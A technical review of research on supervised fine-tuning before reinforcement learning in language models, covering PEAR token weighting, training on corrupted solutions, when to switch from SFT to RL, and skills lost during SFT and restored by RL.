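Checkpoints with similar pass@k can perform differently in RL even when they were trained with the same SFT loss. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-Coder-3B checkpoints that differ only in the length of SFT. Their pass@64 was between 90% and 93%, but the best pass@10 during RL ranged from 81% for the shortest SFT to 48% for the longest. A fuller evaluation after RL found a much smaller gap, 60% against 55%. Aphale and Liu attribute the differences to low entropy after long SFT. They found no reversal on a second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B.

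Pass@k at a large k remains a sensible way to rank checkpoints trained with the same loss on different data, but it doesn't show how the policy will respond to RL updates. There is little evidence that it can be used to choose the right loss, so a team comparing losses should run at least a short RL trial on a checkpoint trained with each.

### Examples that the student would not write

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversals to a mismatch between the two stages. In their experiment, they trained a student model on solutions written by a larger teacher, Qwen3-8B. During SFT, the student therefore learns to continue the teacher's text rather than its own.

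This matters most for long solutions that try an idea, abandon it and try another. Suppose the teacher often opens with a step A because it can follow A with B and C and reach the answer. Standard SFT teaches the student to write A as well. If the student rarely follows A with B and C, it will start solutions that it can't finish, and its samples during RL will seldom reach the answer that made A useful for the teacher.

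A standard tool for this kind of mismatch is importance sampling, which estimates an average over one distribution using samples from another:

E over y from π_θ of f(y) = E over y from π_β of [π_θ(y)/π_β(y)] · f(y)

Here π_θ is the student, π_β is the teacher and f is any quantity of interest, such as the loss. An answer that the teacher produces 4% of the time and the student 1% of the time gets a weight of 0.25, because it appears four times as often in the teacher's samples as in the student's. The identity holds only if the teacher can produce every answer the student can.

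An earlier method, iw-SFT, which is included in the survey by Jiang and colleagues, also weights SFT data with such ratios. It multiplies the loss on a whole answer by a ratio of two probabilities for that answer. PEAR can do the same, but by default it gives each token its own weight, based on the tokens that follow it.

### PEAR step by step

PEAR leaves the SFT loss as it is and changes how much each token counts:

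1. For each token in an example, divide the student's probability for it by the teacher's, given the same preceding text. Call this ratio Δₜ.
2. Combine the ratios into weights. The sequence version multiplies all the ratios in the answer and gives every token the result. The token version gives each token the product of the ratios after it. The block version divides the answer into short blocks and gives all the tokens in a block the product of the ratios after that block.
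3. Clip the ratios and the weights so that neither becomes extreme.
4. Multiply each token's loss by its weight, treating the weight as a constant when computing the update.

Take an answer with four tokens, A, B, C and D. The student would happily write A, but is unlikely to continue as the teacher did:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probability | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Teacher's probability | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
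| Ratio Δ | 1.2 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Sequence weight | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Token weight | 0.028 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Block weight (blocks of two) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

The token weight for A is 0.11 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.028. The student assigns A a fairly high probability, but PEAR gives it almost no weight because the student is unlikely to write what follows. C gets full weight despite its low probability because the student is likely to write what comes after it. DFT would instead give A more weight (0.6) than C (0.2).

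Real answers run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, so the products explode or vanish. In a 1,000-token answer, the product is 0.00004 if every ratio is 0.99 and about 21,000 if every ratio is 1.01. Blocks stop the weight from changing abruptly from one token to the next, but they don't shorten these products.

Zhang and colleagues therefore clip the logarithm of each ratio to between −0.08 and 0.3, which keeps the ratio between 0.92 and 1.35. They also multiply a token's weight by 0.999 for every later token, and clip the final weight to between about 0.00005 and 148.

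In the four-token example, clipping raises the ratios for B and C to 0.92. A's token weight therefore rises from 0.028 to 0.85, and the sequence weight rises from 0.033 to 1.02. A single unlikely token can now reduce the weight of earlier tokens by only 8%, but 50 in a row would still reduce it to about 0.02. The limits are also lopsided, because one ratio at the top of the range cancels nearly four at the bottom.

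The clipped weights no longer estimate an average over the student's answers, so the importance-sampling argument motivates PEAR but doesn't prove that it should work. Zhang and colleagues tried four clipping ranges and got pass@64 scores between 48.8% and 55.0%. But they measured these before RL, and their own results are a reason not to choose settings by pre-RL scores.

### What PEAR gained

In maths, the solutions again came from Qwen3-8B, and the RL problems from the DAPO dataset. The table shows scores after GRPO for the token version of PEAR and for standard SFT. The average covers five benchmarks.

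| Starting model | Average pass@1, standard | Average pass@1, PEAR | AIME 2025 pass@8, standard | AIME 2025 pass@8, PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 28% | 33% | 14% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 14% | 39% | 5% | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 39% | 43% | 21% | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 35% | 41% | 35% | 35% |

PEAR typically raises average pass@1 by four to six points. The 25-point gain on the DeepSeek model reflects the poor performance of standard SFT there as much as the effect of PEAR.

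The headline gain of 14.6 points in pass@8 on AIME 2025 needs some caution because the competition has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to about four more problems solved within eight attempts. Drawing 64 answers per problem makes the score on those 30 problems more precise, but it can't show how the models would do on another 30. There was no gain on the largest model.

The average over benchmarks and the results on other tasks are better evidence. After SFT on SynLogic puzzles and RL on Enigmata, a different puzzle collection, PEAR beat standard SFT by 5 to 25 points at all four Qwen3 sizes. It also led by 18 points on SynLogic with DAPO instead of GRPO. On IF-Eval, which tests instruction following, a 0.6-billion-parameter model reached 58% with PEAR and 37% with standard SFT.

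PEAR's explanation depends on what follows each token, so Zhang and colleagues also tried weighting each token by its own ratio alone. After RL, this did worse than standard SFT in maths on three of the four Qwen3 sizes, while PEAR did better than standard SFT on all four. PEAR's SFT updates were also closer in direction to the later GRPO updates than standard SFT's were, and the model's weights changed less during RL.

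Other results fit the explanation less well. A light KL penalty brought the 1.7B model to 42.8% on SynLogic after RL, nearly matching PEAR's 45.0%, without using the teacher's probabilities. A second PEAR run in the same table scored 32.5% after SFT, the highest of all, but 22.5% after RL, below standard SFT. On the 1.7B model, PEAR's default token version reached 45.0%, compared with 57.5% for the sequence version and 68.8% for blocks of eight tokens. The coarser versions should not have done so much better if the exact weight on each token were what mattered.

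PEAR also needs the teacher's probability for every token, which a team won't have if the examples came from people or a closed model. Zhang and colleagues tried other Qwen3 models as stand-ins for the true teacher. The best of them, Qwen3-32B, matched the full method on the 1.7B model, and every stand-in beat standard SFT. These models are closely related to the true teacher, so a stand-in for a human author might work less well.

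### SFT on wrong reasoning

Misra and colleagues asked whether the reasoning in SFT examples has to be correct when RL follows. They found that corrupting the SFT data made little difference after RL.

To make realistic mistakes, they collected 601 wrong solutions from an early GRPO run and sorted them into six types, such as using the wrong operation, inventing a number or leaving out a step. A program then inserted one of these mistakes into correct GSM8K solutions and recalculated everything after it. In one problem, the last step 12 × 3/2 = 18 became 12 × 3 × 2 = 72, and the final answer changed to 72.

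The 361 training sets covered every combination of:

- the six types of mistake;
- a mistake in the first equation or the last;
- wrong reasoning with a wrong answer, wrong reasoning with the right answer, or right reasoning with a wrong answer;
- ten levels of corruption, from 10% of the examples to all of them;

plus one clean set.

SFT scores fell steadily as the share of corrupted examples rose. Average pass@2 was 43.6% after training on clean data and 13.8% when every example was corrupted. Mistakes in the first equation lowered scores more than mistakes in the last, and correct reasoning with a wrong answer lowered them most. Anyone choosing data by SFT score would have considered these differences important.

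After GRPO on the original, uncorrupted problems, the average at every level of corruption was within half a point of the clean model's score. Even the model that scored worst after SFT, with a pass@2 of almost zero, recovered.

That recovery is surprising because GRPO learns nothing from groups that are all wrong, and a pass@2 of 0.04% means that only about one group of eight in 600 would contain a correct answer. But each run lasted 40,000 steps with eight rollouts per step, so about 60 groups would contain a correct answer even if the model never improved, and each success makes the next more likely. The model may also have had little to relearn. If it had learned to reason correctly and then write down a wrong number, RL only had to teach it to copy its own result.

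RL did not erase every difference left by SFT, though. Nearly all the models that began with three-line addition examples, whether the sums were right or wrong, scored higher after RL than every model that began with GSM8K solutions. So SFT on full solutions seems to have lowered the final score by about nine points, even when the solutions were correct. Misra and colleagues suggest that longer training on one style of solution restricted what the model tried during RL.

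The size of that disadvantage is uncertain. Eight addition examples with correct sums led to only 60.9%, about eight points less than eight with wrong sums. It is hard to see why wrong sums would help, so that gap may be partly luck. The advantage over full solutions still held for nearly all the other sets of addition examples, which had 16 to 256 examples each.

The results without SFT also suggest that SFT mainly taught the model the answer format. The checker accepted an answer only if it came after a fixed marker. The model trained with RL alone had a pass@32 of 80.1%, more than twice its pass@2, so it could produce an acceptable answer to most problems, but not reliably.

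The checker also didn't assess the reasoning. The paper's title describes RL as unlearning corrupted reasoning, but the scores show only that final-answer accuracy recovered, and a model can reach a right answer despite a wrong step. The experiments used one small model and grade-school problems, and the correct answers to all of them were available during RL. A team whose RL problems are much harder, or don't cover the topics in its SFT data, can't count on the same recovery.

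*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) reports a similar recovery on other reasoning tasks, and a case where it fails. Models trained on incorrect solutions generally changed during RL in the same way as models trained on correct ones. But when the experimenters shuffled the data so that each prompt was paired with a well-formed solution to a different problem, RL became extremely ineffective.

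The wrong examples in Misra and colleagues' study still addressed the question in the prompt, even when their arithmetic made no sense. Shuffled examples teach the model to ignore the question, so it rarely reaches a right answer in a way that RL could reinforce. When preparing SFT data for a model that will go on to RL, checking that every solution belongs to its prompt is therefore probably more urgent than checking every line of arithmetic.

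## How long to run SFT before starting RL

Kang and colleagues found that repeating the same SFT examples too many times leaves RL with less to gain. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* that SFT should run until validation loss stops falling, and that RL should start only then. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Ding and colleagues got their best results on a very large dataset. When they repeated a smaller, easier one many times, RL had less to gain there too.

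### SFT gain, RL gain and the ceiling

Ding and colleagues split the final score into three parts:

final score = base model's score + SFT gain + RL gain

One study trained Qwen2.5-14B on 55,000 maths solutions and ran 200 steps of RL from three starting points. The scores are pass@1 on six maths benchmarks.

| SFT steps before RL | Base score | SFT gain | RL gain | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
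| 0 | 59.8 | 0 | 14.7 | 74.5 |
| 172 | 59.8 | 15.9 | 3.1 | 78.8 |
| 1,720 | 59.8 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 79.8 |

The run with the largest RL gain had the lowest final score. A small RL gain is therefore not a sign of a bad SFT checkpoint, since SFT may already have made most of the improvement that RL would have. The benefit of SFT also grows slowly. In the last two rows, ten times as much SFT raised the score before RL by 2.9 points, but the score after RL by only 1.0.

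The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, with RL from 32 SFT checkpoints. RL runs of different lengths are hard to compare, so Ding and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each one:

score after RL compute x = S + (A − S) / (1 + (x/C)^−B)

S is the score after SFT, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches as RL compute grows without limit. C is the compute at which RL has produced half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Three of the fits also needed a small offset added to S. The difference A − S is the headroom, which Ding and colleagues call plasticity.

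The ceiling, A, is an extrapolation from a fitted curve. Ding and colleagues held back the later part of each run from the fit, and the curves' predictions for that part were off by about 0.9 points on average. The ceiling lies even further beyond the fitted data, so its error may be larger. Neighbouring checkpoints can also have very different ceilings. On one dataset, three in a row came out at 77.8, 82.8 and 80.3. A difference of a point or two between two ceilings therefore means little unless other checkpoints show the same pattern.

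### Four phases of SFT

Ding and colleagues divide an SFT run into phases by comparing the validation loss with the lowest value it reaches at any point in the run:

- In the adaptive phase, the loss is still falling and has not yet come within 2% of the minimum.
- In the stable phase, it is within 2% of the minimum.
- In mild overfitting, it has risen to between 2% and 10% above the minimum.
- In severe overfitting, it is at least 10% above.

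If the minimum loss is 0.37, the stable phase covers losses up to about 0.377, and severe overfitting starts at about 0.407. A team can set these thresholds only after the loss has reached its minimum, because while the loss is still falling, the newest checkpoint always has the lowest loss so far and would look stable. The team would therefore save checkpoints, train until the loss has clearly flattened or started to rise, and then go back to choose one.

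The largest SFT dataset had 889,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. These are half of the 12 checkpoints from that run, with compute in exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ arithmetic operations):

| SFT steps | Passes through the data | SFT compute | Score after SFT | Headroom | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 0.2 | 35 | 69.2 | 13.4 | 82.5 |
| 720 | 0.4 | 70 | 71.9 | 8.8 | 80.7 |
| 1,800 | 1 | 175 | 74.1 | 6.9 | 81.0 |
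| 3,600 | 2 | 349 | 76.5 | 6.6 | 83.1 |
| 7,200 | 4 | 698 | 77.3 | 6.7 | 84.0 |
| 14,080 | 8 | 1,366 | 76.2 | 7.8 | 84.0 |

Ding and colleagues highlight the rise in the ceiling from 80.7 at 720 steps, in the adaptive phase, to 84.0 at 7,200 steps, in the stable phase. That comparison makes switching early look worse than it needs to, because the first checkpoint has a ceiling of 82.5 after a twentieth of the SFT compute. Still, each of the seven checkpoints from 3,600 steps onwards has a higher ceiling than any of the five earlier ones, and the averages are 83.3 and 80.9. I would be surprised if noise in the fits explained the whole difference.

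Most of the benefit came from the first two passes through the data. Kang and colleagues also found that Mistral's score after RL levelled off at two passes.

The Llama3.2-3B results are more direct evidence because Ding and colleagues reported the best score each model actually reached in 200 steps of RL. On the same 889,000 solutions, the best run that started RL early reached 65.5, and the best that started in the stable phase reached 70.4. Switching to RL later also helped Qwen2.5-7B outside mathematics. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, RL reached 57% when it started after 10,800 SFT steps, compared with 51% after 360.

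On a set of 102,000 easy problems, the best ceiling came during mild overfitting, so a small rise in validation loss isn't a reason to discard a checkpoint. But when Ding and colleagues overfit further, continuing SFT to 6,120 steps (about 31 passes), RL could add much less and the ceiling dropped sharply.

### The answer depends on the compute budget

A ceiling is the level a checkpoint would approach with unlimited RL, which no team has. The first checkpoint's curve is unusually flat (C = 10 and B = 0.7), so it needs around 670 exaFLOPs of RL to get 95% of its gain, compared with about 100 for the checkpoint at 7,200 steps.

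Putting the fitted values back into the formula gives a rough estimate of the final score when SFT and RL share a fixed budget:

| Total compute (exaFLOPs) | RL starts after 35 | RL starts after 349 | RL starts after 698 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79.7 | – | – |
| 400 | 81.5 | 82.4 | – |
| 800 | 81.9 | 83.1 | 83.7 |

The dashes mark budgets that run out before SFT reaches that point. A team with 100 exaFLOPs should clearly switch early, since spending all of it on SFT gives a score of only about 73. The later start becomes better somewhere below 400 exaFLOPs. These estimates include the noise in the fits, and some may assume more RL than Ding and colleagues ran, so the order within each row is more reliable than the exact scores.

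### Small datasets stall

The smallest dataset, S1K, contains 1,000 carefully chosen solutions. It looks extremely efficient if we stop at SFT, because Qwen2.5-7B reached a pass@1 of 74.1 after 2.3 exaFLOPs, while the run on 889,000 examples needed 175 exaFLOPs to reach the same score. But the checkpoint trained on more examples had more room to improve, with a ceiling of 81.0 compared with 76.4 for S1K.

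More SFT on S1K didn't help. Between the first and fifth passes, the score after SFT rose by 4.5 points, but the ceiling fell by about a point.

At nearly equal SFT compute, the larger dataset gave a higher ceiling in all five possible comparisons, by 0.4 to 5.6 points and by 2.7 on average. The gap was largest after 35 exaFLOPs, when the model trained on a random set of 102,000 solutions had seen each one almost twice and had a ceiling of 76.9. The model trained on the larger set had seen only a fifth of its examples and had a ceiling of 82.5. A larger dataset therefore helps by providing more distinct examples, as well as by allowing a longer run.

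I find the evidence on problem difficulty weaker. Ding and colleagues compared 102,000 easy problems, which a small reasoning model solved in all four attempts, with 102,000 hard ones, which it solved at most once. The best ceiling was 78.8 on the easy set and 82.8 on the hard set. But the hard solutions are almost four times as long, so the same number of steps took about 4.5 times the compute. At similar compute (99 exaFLOPs for easy, 89 for hard), the ceilings were 77.8 and 78.1. The 82.8 also comes from a single high checkpoint, and the hard set's average lead over five checkpoints was 1.8 points.

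### Can validation loss compare datasets?

Kang and colleagues did not use validation loss to rank checkpoints trained on different datasets, because the losses weren't comparable. If each model is tested on held-out examples from its own dataset, a model trained on short, predictable solutions will usually have a lower loss simply because its test text is easier to predict.

Ding and colleagues avoided this by testing every model on the same 199 held-out solutions. Across their SFT datasets, the minimum validation loss had a correlation of −0.92 with the highest ceiling for Qwen2.5-7B. For Llama3.2-3B, the correlation with the best score after RL was −0.96. A separate comparison on Qwen2.5-7B varied mainly the amount of data:

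| Number of SFT examples | Minimum validation loss | Highest ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (S1K) | 0.51 | 77.3 |
| 102,000 | 0.42 | 79.7 |
| 220,000 | 0.41 | 82.6 |
| 440,000 | 0.39 | 82.8 |
| 889,000 | 0.37 | 84.0 |

The ranking is perfect, but the loss doesn't predict how large the differences will be. In the second row, a drop of 0.09 in loss goes with a gain of 2.4 points, while in the third, a drop of only 0.01 goes with a gain of 2.9 points.

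A shared held-out set resolves the apparent conflict by making the numbers comparable, but it puts models trained on S1K at a disadvantage that has nothing to do with RL. The 199 solutions in it came from the same two collections as every training set except S1K. Without S1K, the correlation in the table weakens from −0.94 to −0.87 and is based on only four datasets.

All of the solutions also came from DeepSeek-R1, so these experiments don't test students trained on another teacher's solutions. If those solutions were equally good but written in a different style, a student trained on them might give R1's wording a low probability, and so have a high loss, yet still be an excellent starting point for RL. A team choosing between teachers could hold out some solutions from each and measure every model's loss on all of them. This would at least show how much the ranking depends on which teacher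 wrote the test solutions.

Validation loss may also be no better here than the ordinary SFT score. For the five main Qwen datasets, the best pass@1 after SFT has a correlation of 0.99 with the highest ceiling. On Llama, scores after SFT already ranged from 24.2 to 67.7, and RL added less than three points to any of them, so almost any reasonable measure taken before RL would have ranked the datasets well. The S1K example doesn't contradict this. Its two runs had equal scores and very different ceilings, but one had reached its best score while the other was still improving. Comparing each dataset at its best checkpoint removes that difference.

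The highest ceiling is also a maximum over the checkpoints tried, so a dataset with more checkpoints has more chances of a lucky fit. Ding and colleagues tried 12 for the largest dataset but only five for each of the other four main ones.

### Evidence for less SFT

The clearest case against long SFT comes from heavy repetition. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, trained EvoLM-4B on maths solutions and compared checkpoints after two and 32 passes:

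| | 2 passes | 32 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.111 | 0.002 |
| Entropy | 0.184 | 0.024 |
| MATH-500 pass@1 | 15.2 | 15.8 |
| Increase from pass@1 to pass@k | 15.3 | 11.2 |

The extra 30 passes raised pass@1 by 0.6 points, but pass@k fell from 30.5 to 27.0. RL then gave much smaller gains on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. A team looking only at pass@1 would have picked the wrong checkpoint, but could have seen the problem in either entropy or pass@k.

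Gradient norm could also be misleading. During RL, the overtrained model had larger gradients than the other model, but its weights moved less. This can happen because common optimisers rescale gradients by their recent size, so large gradients that keep changing direction can largely cancel out.

Liu and colleagues also propose a way to repair a model after too much SFT. They average its weights with the base model's, then reset the neurons that contribute most to its overconfident predictions to their base values. They report that this consistently improved RL from overtrained checkpoints in maths and agent tasks. Weight averaging alone takes so little compute that it is worth trying before repeating the SFT run.

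Bansal and colleagues asked whether SFT was needed. They took checkpoints from throughout the 50-billion-token pretraining of their 1-billion-parameter model and trained each one in three separate ways: RL alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by RL. Each run continued until it stopped improving. RL alone did about as well on GSM8K as SFT followed by RL once the model had been pretrained on about 10 billion tokens.

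Even after 4 billion tokens, RL could raise pass@1 from about 2% to 18%, but it was unreliable at that stage. Some random seeds didn't improve at all, and Bansal and colleagues left those runs out of the main results.

The result also depended on running SFT on only one solution per problem. The dataset has about 23 per problem on average, and when SFT used all of them, SFT followed by RL had the best pass@1. Bansal and colleagues regard one solution as the realistic case, because many good solutions to the same problem are expensive to collect. They are less expensive to collect in maths, where a team with a strong open model can sample as many as it likes and check the answers.

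On the harder MATH problems, RL alone scored lower than SFT. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly maths and reasoning text to pretraining let RL alone match SFT. Making the model four times larger raised its scores, but RL did not improve the larger model by more than it improved the smaller one. In effect, the extra pretraining partly replaced SFT.

They also tried removing the switch from SFT to RL. At every step, they computed one SFT update and one RL update from the same weights, each with its own optimiser, and applied the average. This gave the best pass@32 of any recipe using one solution per problem, but a lower pass@1 than RL alone or SFT alone.

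Yu and colleagues list further evidence for a light SFT stage in their survey. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, found that early checkpoints can be better starting points for RL. In models that reason about images as well as text, two studies found that SFT could hurt later RL or leave the model worse than RL alone would, and a third found that SFT helped mainly when the base model was weak. Yu and colleagues also cite Ding and colleagues in support of early checkpoints, but Ding and colleagues concluded the opposite.

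### Why the studies disagree

Whether SFT is necessary before RL depends largely on how often the base model already solves the RL problems. Llama3.2-3B scored 2.1 on Ding and colleagues' benchmarks, and RL alone raised that only to 3.0, because RL has almost nothing to reinforce when so few answers are correct. Qwen2.5-7B started at 46.7 and reached about 74 with RL alone. The model in *RL Excursions* was small, but a fifth of its pretraining data was high-quality maths. A team can measure its model's success rate on the RL problems in an afternoon.

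"Early" and "late" also mean different things in these studies. Ding and colleagues' earliest checkpoint on the large dataset had been trained on about 184,000 solutions, more than many complete SFT runs use. Their best results came after four to eight passes through 889,000 examples, while Liu and colleagues' overtrained model was trained for 32 passes through its data. When Ding and colleagues trained for a similar number of passes on the easy set, they saw the same damage. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide for applying advice from one project to another, and the number of different examples and the number of passes through them are more useful.

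The RL method matters too. Ding and colleagues' main experiments used a version of DAPO, which filters out unanimous groups. After long SFT, a model probably produces many of these groups, and plain GRPO wastes that part of each batch. In one of their comparisons, plain GRPO collapsed when started from a checkpoint with 10,800 SFT steps, while RL with this filtering improved steadily to 78.1. Kang and colleagues used GRPO throughout, which may partly explain why extra SFT looked more harmful in their experiments.

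Changing other parts of the RL setup also had a large effect. The later experiments started from the same SFT checkpoint but used a looser upper clipping limit and different problems, and their fitted ceiling was 83.1. The five-point gap is only approximate because a fitted ceiling is not a score the model reached, but it is larger than the 3.3 points that Ding and colleagues highlight between early and late switching. A switching point tuned for one RL setup may not be the best one for another.

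Finally, the benchmark mix may favour long SFT. After Ding and colleagues removed problems that resembled their training data, 1,317 of the remaining 2,157 came from GSM8K. If every problem counts equally, these grade-school questions make up 61% of the score. Most current models solve nearly all of them, so the average barely reflects differences on the olympiad-level problems, where a wider range of attempts should matter most.

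## Skills lost during SFT and partly restored by RL

Most of the scores so far come from problems like those the models trained on. SFT can also damage skills that such problems don't test, and RL sometimes partly restores them.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) gave the best-known account of this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained one SFT checkpoint of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B further with either RL or more SFT, using equal compute. On a card game whose rule changed between training and testing, RL raised the success rate from 11.5% to 15.0%, while more SFT lowered it to 3.4%. In a street-navigation task, the model learned to answer with compass directions and was tested on answering with left and right. RL raised its accuracy per step from 80.8% to 91.8%, while more SFT lowered it to 1.3%.

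Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, saw the same contrast when they started RL at the end of SFT. But they also tested earlier SFT checkpoints and found that the model had done better under the changed rule early in SFT than it did after RL. They propose revising the slogan to "SFT forgets, RL recovers."

### A card game with a changed rule

In the card game GeneralPoints, the model gets four cards and must combine their values into a formula that equals 24, using each card once. The prompt gives the values of J, Q and K, which are always 10 during training and 11, 12 and 13 in the changed version. With an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) is correct under the training rule, and (6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3 is correct under the changed one. Tests under the training rule are in-distribution, and those under the changed rule are out-of-distribution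 (OOD).

The model gets several attempts at each game, with a message from the checker after each failure, and solving it once counts as a success. In Chu and colleagues' experiments, RL improved the changed-rule score by 6.0 points with ten attempts but by only 0.5 with one.

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and Qwen2.5-7B on this game and tested them on 234 games. These are success rates from one of their SFT runs, in percent:

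| SFT checkpoint | Training rule | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.8 | 16.2 |
| 400 | 37.6 | 11.5 |
| 800 | 64.0 | 6.0 |
| 1,200 | 76.1 | 4.7 |

The changed-rule score fell from 38 games to 11, a drop far too large to be chance. The score peaked at checkpoint 140 for Llama and 120 for Qwen. Jin and colleagues found the same early peak and decline in navigation and in a matrix task where they trained models to compute ranks and tested them on determinants.

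### Why the SFT metrics looked healthy

Throughout the decline, loss kept falling on both training and held-out games, and accuracy on held-out games kept rising. The model was getting better at new games as long as a king still counted as 10, whereas ordinary overfitting would have raised the held-out loss.

The SFT loss couldn't have prevented this, because a king counts as 10 in every training example. A model that uses the rule in the prompt can have the same loss as one that ignores it and always writes 10 for a king. Testing on more held-out games under the training rule wouldn't distinguish them either.

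Even the loss on correct changed-rule answers would have been misleading, because it began to rise around checkpoint 50 while accuracy under the changed rule kept rising until checkpoint 140. Jin and colleagues explain this by the two parts of an answer, which lists the card values and then gives a formula. The model was misreading face cards more often, which made the correct text very unlikely, but its arithmetic was improving, so it was more likely to find a formula when it read the cards correctly. To see the peak in accuracy, a team would have had to let the model play changed-rule games and count the wins.

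### Where RL recovers the loss

Jin and colleagues then started separate RL runs from checkpoints between 0 and 1,600, mainly using PPO. For Llama, RL improved the changed-rule score only when it started from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200, where accuracy under the training rule was roughly 40% to 80%.

Their explanation is that RL needs a mixture of successes and failures. PPO, like GRPO, learns little when nearly every answer gets the same reward. Its value network learns to predict that reward, so the advantages shrink towards zero. Early checkpoints fail too often to provide this mixture, while very late ones succeed too often or produce answers that are too similar.

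To turn this into a diagnostic, they collected the advantages from each run's rollouts in a histogram and computed

H = −Σ p(b) log p(b)

D = Σ p(b) log [p(b)/q(b)]

where p(b) is the share of advantages in bin b, and q(b) is the share that a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put there. H is low when most advantages fall in a few bins, and D is high when the histogram has sharp spikes or several separate peaks. RL recovered the lost skill where H was above 2.55, D was below 0.16 and the average advantage was close to zero.

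A team could in principle measure these on the first few batches of RL, which is useful when a full run takes 12 hours on eight H100 GPUs. But the thresholds come from the same runs they are supposed to explain. H also depends on bin width, and halving the width adds about 0.69, so an H of 2.55 means little to a team that bins its advantages differently.

The accuracy range doesn't carry over well to Qwen. Jin and colleagues ran GRPO from 16 of its checkpoints, and these are seven of them:

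| SFT checkpoint | Training rule, before RL | Training rule, after RL | Changed rule, before RL | Changed rule, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1 | 20.6 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| 300 | 32.1 | 32.9 | 17.5 | 13.3 |
| 500 | 32.1 | 32.9 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| 800 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 14.1 | 19.7 |
| 1,100 | 57.3 | 63.3 | 13.7 | 16.2 |
| 1,300 | 60.7 | 57.3 | 18.0 | 8.6 |
| 1,600 | 67.5 | 73.1 | 12.8 | 9.8 |

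RL raised the changed-rule score when it started from any of the eight checkpoints between 400 and 1,100, and lowered it when it started from any of the other eight. Such a regular pattern is unlikely to be luck. Checkpoints 300 and 500 had the same accuracy under the training rule, but RL lowered the changed-rule score from 300 and raised it from 500. From checkpoint 1,200 onwards, accuracy under the training rule was between 61% and 68%, well inside the supposed recovery range, but RL lowered the changed-rule score every time.

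A shortage of mixed rewards can't easily explain those late failures. Jin and colleagues' GRPO tests used groups of four. If all games were equally hard, all four attempts would get the same reward in about 16% of groups at 61% accuracy and about 22% at 32% accuracy. The model also clearly learned from RL at checkpoint 1,600, since its score under the training rule rose by more than five points.

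A more likely reason is that RL also trains under the old rule. A model that always reads a king as 10 loses no reward under that rule, so once SFT has made the habit strong enough, RL can reinforce it. Chu and colleagues had already reported a similar case. They started RL from a heavily overtrained navigation checkpoint that had below 1% accuracy under the changed rule, and RL couldn't restore its accuracy.

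Jin and colleagues point out that most games have several solutions, which may explain why RL helps from the middle checkpoints. For the ace, 3, 6 and 10, the formula 3 × 10 × 1 − 6 is as good as the one in the training data, but SFT penalizes it and RL rewards it. RL may therefore strengthen general arithmetic, whereas SFT was teaching particular formulas. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately, for instance by running RL only on games with one solution.

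### The same test on general benchmarks

Jin and colleagues also tried a more typical pipeline, with SFT on maths solutions from Open-R1, an open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, followed by RL on maths problems using DAPO. The OOD score averages six benchmarks covering science, general knowledge, instruction following, safety and truthfulness.

The later paper *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) appears to report on the same Qwen checkpoints, since the maths scores are identical. It remeasures the OOD benchmarks with four answers per question and adds a Llama model.

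| Model | Answers per question | Before SFT | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 55.26 | 51.11 | 54.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 54.08 | 52.66 | 55.15 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1 | 46.36 | 41.98 | 43.57 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4 | 47.32 | 41.12 | 44.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 41.57 | 43.31 | 43.89 |

The 3B model is the clearest case of lasting damage. In the original measurements, RL recovered 36% of its loss, compared with 85% for the 7B model. With four answers per question, the 7B model finished about a point above where it started, and SFT had not lowered the Llama model's average score.

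The averages also hide a skill that RL didn't restore. On the instruction-following test IFEval, the 7B model fell from 61.4 to 52.1 during SFT and was still at 52.3 after RL. Its average nearly recovered because two knowledge benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, ended more than four points above their starting values.

For the 3B model, Jin and colleagues started RL from five SFT checkpoints and reported results on four of the benchmarks. RL raised the average score on those four by 2.2 points at checkpoint 600 and 1.2 at 1,400, barely changed it at 200 and 1,800, and lowered it by 2.0 at 2,400. The checkpoint where RL recovers the most isn't necessarily the best place to start it. The best final average, 53.5, came from checkpoint 200, because SFT had done less damage by then.

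### Does RL rarely beat the SFT peak?

Jin and colleagues conclude that RL mainly restores skills the model lost during SFT and rarely raises performance above that of the best earlier SFT checkpoint. Their evidence for this conclusion is weaker than their evidence that the model loses skills during SFT.

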